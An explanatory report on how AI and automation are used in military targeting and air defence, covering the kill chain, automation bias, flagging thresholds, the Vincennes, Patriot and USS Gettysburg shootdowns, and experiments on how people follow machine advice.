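# AI in defence and security systems: what it gains and how it fails

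## What AI does in defence and security systems

Armed forces, border guards and intelligence services use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data, choose among targets, steer weapons and protect computer networks. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists autonomous weapons, decision support, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis as uses of AI. Most of the newer systems use machine learning, in which a model extracts patterns from a large set of examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. But decision-support systems date from the 1970s, and the early ones ran on intricate decision trees, according to Wood, Robbins and colleagues in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026).

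Wood and colleagues also warn that an objection to one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. For example, a face-matching program can be ethnically biased. A program that transcribes speech doesn't process faces, but it may make many errors with dialect. It helps to separate systems by the job they do. Some detect things in sensor data, some rank or recommend options, and some act within limits that people set beforehand.

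### Three jobs

A detection system takes in raw data, such as camera images, radar returns or intercepted calls, and flags what may be important. MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir, draws on satellites, radars, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Its image models detect and track vehicles and structures, and users can set rules that trigger an alert. The firm Primer makes a narrower tool for intercepted audio. The company says it filters out music and interference, translates Russian speech and condenses it into bullet points. Wood and colleagues, who describe both products, take much of the detail from the makers' marketing.

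A decision-support system gathers and analyses data and recommends an action, which a person accepts or rejects. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe systems that forecast enemy troop movements, propose a course of action or nominate targets. Software that ranks potential targets influences which ones its user looks at. Wolf explains in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that such a system may even propose a particular person as a target, but a human operator still makes the final decision.

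Weapons that act within set limits select and attack targets on their own once someone has switched them on. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists four examples that the United States and other countries have fielded for decades: Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships at close range; the US Navy's Aegis combat system; the US Army's Patriot air defence missiles; and loitering munitions of the Harpy type, which circle over an area until they find a target. Designers and commanders can limit what types of target these weapons attack, where and for how long. Such weapons need not contain AI, and some classifications include the landmine.

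Machine learning lets these weapons recognise more, and makes them depend on training data. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to fixed targets without its operator in an emergency. Its developers trained the algorithm on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would fill less than ten hours of film, and question whether that is enough. The comparison is rough, because well-chosen still images vary far more than consecutive film frames, and Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the developers probably chose their images carefully.

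A single machine can do more than one of these jobs. In Patriot's manual mode, the operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has selected, while in auto-fire mode the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that settings, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine what kind of system a machine is. The mode also changes how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, the civilian is harmed only if a person fails to catch the error and acts on the output.

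### One target through the kill chain

The kill chain is the sequence of steps for finding a possible target, identifying it, approving it, striking it and assessing the result. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose one side has hidden a truck-mounted rocket launcher in a wood near a village, and the other side is looking for it.

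In the find step, a drone films the wood, and a detection model marks one shape as a possible launcher. Under the doctrine, the shape is only a candidate for further investigation. To fix the target, staff point other sensors at the spot, and software combines the radar image, the heat signature and any radio signals until the staff can tell what the object is and exactly where it is. In the track step, software follows the truck from one camera to the next as it drives off. If the cameras lose it, the staff have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

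In the target step, a decision-support system may rank the launcher above two other targets, list the aircraft within range, suggest a munition and estimate the damage to the village. Staff check the plan against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, and an officer with the necessary authority approves or refuses the strike. According to the doctrine, this can be the longest of the six steps. In the engage step, staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator. A missile with its own seeker may pick the truck out of its surroundings in the last seconds, with software acting within limits that people set. In the assess step, a detection model compares images from before and after the strike, and staff judge whether to strike again.

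The Air Force schedules missions against deliberate targets in advance. Dynamic targets appear too late to be included in the plan, and staff may have to complete the targeting in minutes. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives an example from the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber changed course to strike at 2.48 p.m., and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target, but Saddam survived.

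The US Air Force advises staff to carry out steps in parallel to save time. When the aircraft that detects a target also carries weapons, the find and fix steps may nearly merge, and the attack may follow without a lengthy approval process. This leaves fewer chances to notice a mistake. If every step relies on the same drone footage, a wrong identification at the start can also become a shared error that survives all the later steps.

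### Dual-use, and a different problem

Writers on military technology use "dual-use" in two senses. In the first, a tool has both civilian and military uses. Clearview AI built a face search engine from pictures it collected on the internet and offered it to Ukraine, where Wood and colleagues say its likely uses include identifying the dead and screening people at checkpoints. Lufthansa Technik uses sensor records to plan aircraft maintenance, and an air force can apply the same technique to its jets. In the second sense, a tool can be used for both defence and attack. A platform that warns a unit of approaching vehicles can also supply the coordinates for a strike on them, and a program that finds security holes in software can help the owner fix them or an intruder exploit them.

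Both senses concern who uses a tool and for what. A separate claim is that a tool that strengthens a defence also adds ways for that defence to fail, even when the people the tool is meant to help are using it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that systems that reduce a decision-maker's mental effort also encourage that person to hand over judgment they should keep. The idea predates current AI. In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka did research for NASA on computer aids of the kind found in cockpits. In *Automation*, she argued that aids meant to reduce human error create new kinds of error and new opportunities for it.

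None of this implies that the tools do more harm than good. Skitka's volunteers performed better overall with the aid than without it, although they missed more of the events it did not flag. The ICRC accepts that well-designed decision support may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Commanders also have reason to want it, because modern sensors collect more data than human analysts can read. However, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University observed in 2023 that methods for making AI more robust tend to involve trade-offs in performance, and may solve one problem while worsening another.

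### How people and machines fail together

Overreliance means trusting a system more than its accuracy at the task warrants. A whole organisation can overrely on a system. The British Post Office relied on faulty accounting software, which contained no AI, and 736 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recount in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that people accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence against them, and preferred the unlikely theory that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

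Automation bias is an individual's tendency to over-rely on a machine. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, sometimes with contrary evidence in plain view, as when an officer approves a strike on a timber lorry because the software labelled it a launcher. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when the same officer overlooks a real launcher in the next field because no marker appeared over it.

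Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the user's experience and confidence, the design of the system, and the organisation's rules and habits. Time pressure, workload and stress can make it worse. It is less clear whether training helps. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found the bias in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Yet Kahn and colleagues want qualification standards for users, and CSET recommended in 2025 that operators in lethal operations take official examinations. These positions are compatible if training teaches people where a system tends to fail but does not make their attention less likely to drift. In that case, an examination is worth having but is a weak safeguard on its own.

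The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even though it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* describes the result as an unused system and wasted taxpayer money. In air defence, algorithm aversion can also let a missile through. An armed force therefore needs calibrated trust, which matches how often the system is right in the task at hand, and caution alone will not produce it.

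Opacity makes it hard for users to judge how much to trust a system. A system is opaque when its user cannot see why it gave an output or which data it used. An officer who sees only the word "launcher" and a score of 0.92 does not know whether the model responded to the truck's shape, its position or a radio signal, so the officer does not know what to check. The officer also cannot tell whether a second source is independent of the first. Blanchard and Bruun add that there are few methods for working out when and how such systems might fail, and that some faults are discovered only after significant harm. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives both opacity and automation bias as reasons why decision support can degrade the judgment it is meant to assist.

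Officers can also have too little time to check recommendations. Speed is a main reason for adopting these systems, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that it allows more attacks in quick succession, before better information arrives or anyone discovers that civilians are present. If an officer receives a recommendation every two minutes and a proper check takes twenty, the officer can still approve each strike, as the rules require, but cannot check most of them. They describe the end point as a decision-support system that in practice works as an autonomous weapon, with a person passively approving its recommendations.

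### Choosing a threshold

Some errors remain even when nobody over-trusts the system, but people can influence which errors it makes. In an invented example, 10,000 of the 1,000,000 people in an area are fighters. A system scores each person and flags those above a threshold. With a loose threshold, it flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else, while with a strict threshold it flags 70% of the fighters and 0.1% of everyone else.

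| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged (correct) | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Others flagged (wrong) | 9,900 | 990 |
| Fighters missed | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 48% | 88% |

At the loose threshold the system classifies 98.9% of the population correctly, but more than half of its flags are wrong. This is because the base rate, the share of real threats among everything the system examines, is only 1%. With 99 other people for every fighter, even a small error rate produces more wrong flags than correct ones. A program that flagged nobody would classify 99% of the population correctly. If the area held only 1,000 fighters, the system would produce 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones at the same threshold, so about one flag in twelve would be right.

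Moving from the loose threshold to the strict one spares 8,910 people a wrong flag but misses 2,000 more fighters. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what a flag leads to. If it sends a drone for a closer look, a wrong flag wastes flying time, and the loose threshold may be sensible. If it puts a name on a list for attack, a wrong flag can lead to that person's death. The crew of a ship under missile attack might accept many false alarms, since a single miss could sink the ship. The software cannot calculate how many wrong flags are worth accepting to find one more fighter. Someone in command has to make that choice, and is still making it if they keep the manufacturer's setting.

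The threshold also affects how much time checking takes. If an analyst needs half an hour per flag, the loose threshold creates 9,450 hours of work and the strict one 3,995. A hundred analysts working eight-hour days would need almost twelve days to check the flags from the loose threshold and five to check those from the strict one. Loosening the threshold without adding analysts or allowing more time shortens each check, even if the commander didn't intend that.

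The percentages in such a table hold only for the conditions in which they were measured. A model becomes less accurate when the conditions in use differ from those, a problem called distribution shift. Suppose the model learned to associate frequent changes of address with fighters, and fighting then drives thousands of families from their homes. The share of flags that are wrong could rise steeply even if the threshold stayed the same. CSET advises commanders to specify when, where and in what context their forces may use a decision-support system, and to prepare those forces to change its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change.

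## Air defence, from the Vincennes to the Red Sea

Armed forces automated air defence before most other kinds of fighting because a fast missile leaves a crew so little time. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 40 km away, flying straight at the ship at 1 km per second. If the crew must intercept it at least 10 km from the ship, they have 30 seconds after detection to do so. An interceptor that averages 1 km per second needs 10 of those seconds to fly out, which leaves the crew 20 seconds to identify the object and fire.

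The time to decide is (D − d)/v − d/u, where D is the threat's distance when it is detected, d is the distance at which the interceptor must hit it, v is the threat's speed and u is the interceptor's average speed. The invented examples below keep d at 10 km and u at 1 km per second.

| Threat | Distance at detection | Time until it arrives | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile, 1 km per second | 40 km | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
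| The same missile flying low | 25 km | 25 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Cruise missile, 0.3 km per second | 40 km | 133 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Propeller drone, 0.05 km per second | 40 km | 800 seconds | 590 seconds |

A low-flying missile stays below the horizon for longer, and here the later detection cuts the crew's decision time by three-quarters. The crew in the top row would have to fire its first interceptor at the instant of detection to see it miss and still have time for another. If the radar detects a drone at all, the crew has almost ten minutes.

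### Tracking, classifying and engaging

An air defence system combines successive radar returns into a track with a number, position, course, speed and altitude. Software classifies the track by comparing these values with stored criteria. The system also sends a coded radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. The crew or the software then assigns a weapon and launches an interceptor.

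The criteria for classifying a track can be quite simple. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), lists some of the rules active in the ship's Aegis combat system. One rule labelled an unidentified track "assumed enemy" if it was flying very high at between 1,150 and 2,200 knots, so an airliner at 380 knots could not trigger it.

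The Aegis of 1988 and the Patriot of 2003 were rule-based automation of this kind, and neither used machine learning. USS Gettysburg had a much newer Aegis when it shot down an American jet in 2024, but none of the causes the Navy listed involves machine learning.

Like Patriot, warships have manual and automatic firing modes, and one ship can use both at once. On the day the Vincennes shot down the airliner, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" command in place. To launch the ship's missiles, the captain had to turn a firing key, one officer had to select the missile and another crew member had to authorise the launch.

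The officer who had to select the missile repeatedly pressed the wrong button, and a colleague pressed another button more than twenty times while waiting for him. The first missile left 17 seconds after the captain turned the key. The delay made no difference against an airliner, but it would use up most of the 20 seconds in the first example.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Military aircraft also used the airfield, Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and US intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The ship's radar detected the Airbus at 47 nautical miles. Seven minutes and eight seconds later the ship's missiles hit the plane, killing all 290 people aboard.

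Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. According to the Department of Defense report, Aegis tracked the airliner climbing continuously, and it was at 13,500 feet when the missiles struck. Its speed was about 380 knots, and its transponder sent a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The crew believed an F-14 was descending towards them at increasing speed. After the engagement, the crew reported that the target had been at 7,800 feet and 445 knots.

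The crew's belief that the airliner was an F-14 started with a real signal on a secondary display. An operator saw a momentary Mode II code of a type that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner's track, but for almost 90 seconds his indicator kept accepting transponder replies from an area near Bandar Abbas instead of following the track. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day could carry such signals unusually far. The main Aegis computer never attached a Mode II code to the airliner. Even so, the operator announced an F-14 and a colleague typed that label onto the large screen, so anyone who checked the screen for confirmation saw the crew's own mistaken identification.

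The crew's belief that the airliner was descending is harder to explain. The reports to the captain gave the correct altitude until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A petty officer then began calling out a falling altitude, although his console should have shown the opposite. The captain's adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the read-out in front of him. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he told the inquiry. The large screens the captain was watching could not display altitude in real time.

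Fogarty suggested that the petty officer might have confused range with altitude, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they expect. The error may also have come from a change in the airliner's track number. The airliner was first tracked as 4474, then as 4131 after the frigate USS Sides reported it over a shared data link. A British warship then used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft 110 nautical miles away, and one of the Vincennes's consoles briefly called up that track. Fogarty found no mix-up involving the number 4131. Anyone who still asked for 4474 would have received another aircraft's data, but the inquiry did not conclude that this had happened.

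Early public statements added to the confusion. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the first account by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had described a plane diving at more than 500 mph outside its normal air corridor, but it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor. The tapes show that the main Aegis track did not indicate a descent. They don't establish what the captain and his adviser saw on their own screens, because investigators could not recover the data from those displays.

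The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, put the real time for the decision at less than a minute. The captain was also directing the surface battle, one of his two main guns had jammed, and sharp turns were throwing equipment off desks. One officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the Sides, about 18 miles away, the commanding officer judged the same aircraft to be no threat, but it was not flying towards his ship.

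Fogarty found no negligence by US personnel and no Aegis fault that contributed to the shootdown. He wrote that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. He also held that Iran shared responsibility because it let an airliner fly over a battle. Crowe gave Iran the principal responsibility. He thought it unlikely that the false altitude reports had determined the decision to fire, but Crist believed they may have been pivotal. In a separate copy of its approval, the Department of Defense directed that an administrative censure be withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no one would face discipline.

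The finding that Aegis worked as designed does not show that the design was good. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected track. Both changes would have addressed errors this crew made. Crist also ordered a correction to standing guidance under which crews labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Because of that human order, the airliner began its flight with a hostile label, before anyone mentioned an F-14.

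Automation bias explains little of what happened on the Vincennes. Experiments on trust usually test whether people follow a machine's wrong advice, but the crew had correct data from the machine and believed one another instead. An operator got one misleading code, which mattered because nobody checked it against the rest of the track.

### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq made almost the opposite mistake. The US and its allies had deployed about 60 Patriot batteries against Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, these batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

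In two incidents, the Patriot system classified a friendly aircraft as a missile and the battery shot it down. The system classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. One was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* names its dead crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The other was a US Navy F/A-18, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names its pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

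The crew that shot down the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). Their system classified the aircraft as a threat, and they saw no valid friendly reply. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report relayed that US Central Command blamed a faulty IFF transponder on the Tornado and found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Human approval also failed to catch the error in the F/A-18 case, where the AI Incident Database's heading above The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) describes a misclassification and then approval to fire.

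The Defense Science Board found a problem wider than one aircraft's broken transponder. The military IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft also shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". If the IFF reply failed, the crew of such a battery had few other independent ways to check the classification on their screen.

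The board also criticised how the army operated Patriot. The protocol was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. This suits a heavy missile attack, in which most fast-approaching objects are hostile and operators have no time for discussion. But in Iraq there were nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

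At that base rate, even a tiny error rate is dangerous. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one for every 20,500, but in the board's account they fired at eleven targets, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so almost one in five was friendly. The second figure is the one that matters when the system classifies a target as a missile, but a crew that knew only the first might reasonably trust the classification. The sortie count also understates the task, because each battery could observe the same flight repeatedly. The board estimated that possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions.

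Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, questioned the rules for firing rather than the software. He told the Los Angeles Times that coalition aircraft controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft a Patriot detected had to be friendly. If the system could not tell a plane from a missile, he wanted the rules to be much more restrictive. Such rules would have protected the pilots but left a battery more exposed to a real anti-radiation missile.

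The board wanted operators to have more control, supported by changes to software, displays and training, and it wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, which is when automation is most useful and identifying friendly aircraft is most important. More control helps only if operators have time to use it and information that isn't already in the system's classification. The crew of the Vincennes had plenty of control over its missiles, but the captain still acted on a false report.

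### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement was attacking ships. Navy jets were returning to the carrier. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets within about a minute. The first hit its target and the second missed. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Both aviators in the first jet ejected seconds before impact and survived with minor injuries, according to the American Homefront Project (2025).

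The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown" contacts. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that investigators found the team in the combat information centre believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew made this misidentification themselves, whereas in the Patriot cases the system applied the false missile label. The crew had reason to expect missiles. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that there were reports of more drones in the air.

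At the speed in the table, a cruise missile detected at 40 km would leave a crew about 90 seconds to decide. Fortune (2024) noted that Houthi fire had previously left crews only seconds. But the carrier group was launching and recovering aircraft that night, and its ships and planes had radar and radio links to one another. If the crews used those links well, they could get the information that an "unknown" label lacked.

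The investigation found that they had not. The captain had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it. In a statement that Janes quotes, the Navy blamed too few opportunities for the cruiser and the carrier group to train together, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up and persist when a superior is about to make a mistake. On the Vincennes, one officer had said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but the engagement went ahead.

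The equipment was also partly at fault. The Gettysburg had the latest version of Aegis, yet The Aviationist reports that the Navy spent $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies after the incident. On the Vincennes, by contrast, investigators found that the system had worked as designed. Neither the $55 million nor the "unknown" label proves how much of the error came from the equipment. The U.S. Navy's public summary stressed the need to keep investing in its people, but better training alone could not fix the deficiencies in Aegis.

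Janes reported that engineers had adjusted radars and other Aegis equipment while ships were in the region, to help the equipment cope better with local conditions and combined attacks. Fogarty had described a related problem in 1988, when he wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were mainly for the open ocean. In the Gulf and the Red Sea, the coast is close, and friendly or civilian aircraft share the airspace with threats.

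### What the defences stopped

The 2003 count is the best documented of these results. The Defense Science Board found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight interceptions as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. The board took evidence from the army's missile defence office and Patriot's maker, Raytheon, but also from outside analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses.

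That is between 89% and 100% on a sample of nine, in fairly favourable conditions. The missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as Iraqi Scuds had in 1991, though their short range and the wish to intercept possible chemical warheads at high altitude made the task harder. The figure does not apply to Ukraine, where defenders face large raids of drones and missiles and have added interceptor drones. It also does not measure how much automation contributed, because no comparable batteries worked without it. Still, a single missile that reached a crowded base could have killed many more people than the three aircrew the coalition lost to friendly fire.

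The ratio of hostile targets destroyed to friendly aircraft fired on was less favourable in the Red Sea. The Truman group had shot down four hostile missiles and drones by the time the Gettysburg fired at two of the group's own jets. These figures show how quickly friendly losses can accumulate when a crew is wrong about what is in the sky. The defence may still have been worthwhile, because those four interceptions may have protected a carrier with thousands of people aboard.

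An interception rate that counts only the targets a defence engaged also leaves out threats that nobody detected. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar and other defensive measures had not detected it, and no alarm sounded, according to an army report described in Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The army maintained that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties. Without a track, neither a faster classifier nor a more careful operator could have responded to the drone.

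## Experiments on how people use machine advice

An accident inquiry can establish what a crew did, but not what it would have done with different advice or none. Experimenters can give hundreds of people the same task, change only the advice, and count how often people take it. They can also give wrong advice on purpose, which would be too dangerous with a missile crew under attack. Experiments so far have consistently shown that people sometimes give up a right answer because a machine contradicts it. Estimates of how often this happens range from a few per cent to more than half, and much of that spread arises because the studies count different things.

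### Friend or enemy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults to decide from pictures whether military aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary. Participants judged by a few visible features, such as the shape of the tail. A thousand came from each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

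Participants practised on five pictures with no time limit and were told each time whether they were right. They then made ten more identifications, five easier and five harder, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features of the aircraft partly or wholly hidden. After each first answer, a supposed team member offered an opinion. This adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or switch. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The advice was right or wrong at random, so a well-tested adviser was no more accurate than one still in testing.

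People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The adviser's description made little difference, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching on its advice by 1.7 percentage points. People switched most often for a well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI. Skill made more difference than the description. People who got every practice picture wrong later switched on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score, which is sensible if people know how skilled they are.

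Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The predicted chance of people switching their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the lowest scores, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand. On this account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot trust it about the right amount.

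Switching rates alone can't support all of that. The people who knew most switched less (16%) than the people who knew least (20%), so if the 20% rate is a sign of algorithm aversion, the 16% rate could be one too. Accuracy is better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. The remaining switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

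### The repeat at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants in those rounds could check the aircraft against a guide. They counted a trial as automation bias if the participant switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended.

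| Easier rounds with AI advice | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of wrong-advice trials, if these were half | 18% | 8% |
| Right advice, and did not switch | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| As a share of right-advice trials, if these were half | 90% | 89% |

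The paper's headline rates of following wrong advice, 3.9% for the cadets and 9.0% for the public, are low partly because the denominator includes trials in which the AI was right. A statistical model later in the paper uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It gives 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The fourth row of the table shows that the two pairs of figures are consistent.

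Even the 18% figure understates how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, because it includes trials in which the person's first answer was already wrong. In practice, the public got 52% of the pictures right, barely better than chance, and the cadets got 77%. If each group was as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, the public received wrong advice after a right first answer in about 414 trials and abandoned the right answer in 35% of them. For the cadets, there were about 199 such trials, and they abandoned the right answer in 10%. These are rough estimates, since practice had no time limit.

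The figure for algorithm aversion has a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report that people rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials in both groups, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of every nine, should give about 1,560 trials with advice. The actual total was 1,592, so it must include nearly all such trials, whether or not the AI disagreed with the participant. If the advice was right in half of them, the public "rejected" correct advice nine times out of ten. That is hard to believe unless the count includes people who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed.

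If those people are excluded and practice scores are again a fair guide, about 300 of the public's 718 cases (19% of their trials) and 30 of the cadets' 229 (6%) would be real rejections. The cadets would then be much less averse to the AI than the public, although the paper found no difference. Their 30 rejections would also be not far above their 20 cases of automation bias. The published counts don't allow an exact correction. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. They also cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, although Aegis tracked the airliner correctly but never identified it as civilian.

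The finding that cadets showed less automation bias is better supported, but the cause is unknown. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. Their own model gives some reason for doubt, because a person's AI background did not predict automation bias once the model accounted for which group the person belonged to. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they earned a small amount of course credit.

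One difference looks like calibrated trust. The cadets switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the matched public treated the two almost the same. The label was no guide to the adviser's quality in this experiment, but a test record should be informative in a real headquarters. Relying on it helps only if the testing was sound, and an officer who does so could be misled if an organisation certifies a system for conditions in which nobody tested it.

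### Simulated drone strikes

The advice had a much stronger effect in two experiments presented as drone warfare in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again, and then the participant either fired a missile or withdrew.

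The robot's advice was random, and it disagreed with participants in half of the 12 trials regardless of who was right. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment, with 135 students, and 67.3% of the time in the second, with 423 people online. When it agreed, they almost never changed. In trials where the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% among the students and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. Over all 12 trials the loss was roughly half as large, because accuracy did not fall when the robot agreed.

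Replacing the humanoid robot with a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box made people only slightly less likely to change their identification, which they still did 65.1% of the time. They were more willing to change from "enemy" to "civilian" than the other way round, so Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back. Students who stood by their answer had also been more confident before hearing the robot, at 66% on average compared with 49% for those who gave way.

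Participants would have had difficulty recognising that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time, although Holbrook and colleagues argue that they might have done so. Two independent observers who are each right 72% of the time disagree in about 40% of cases, or roughly five trials in 12, and the robot disagreed in six. Nobody told participants whether they had been right, and they couldn't check their answers against the picture without its symbol. The experiments therefore measure how far people defer to an adviser whose accuracy they can't know, and don't show that people ignore plain evidence that a machine is unreliable.

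Counting only disagreements also exaggerates the gap between this result and the aircraft study's. The advice in that study was right half the time, so it contradicted participants in about half of the rounds. If people switched only when contradicted, the overall switching rate of 23% means they switched in about 46% of disagreements. The robot's manner may explain part of the remaining gap, since most versions of it argued with participants and thanked them for changing their minds.

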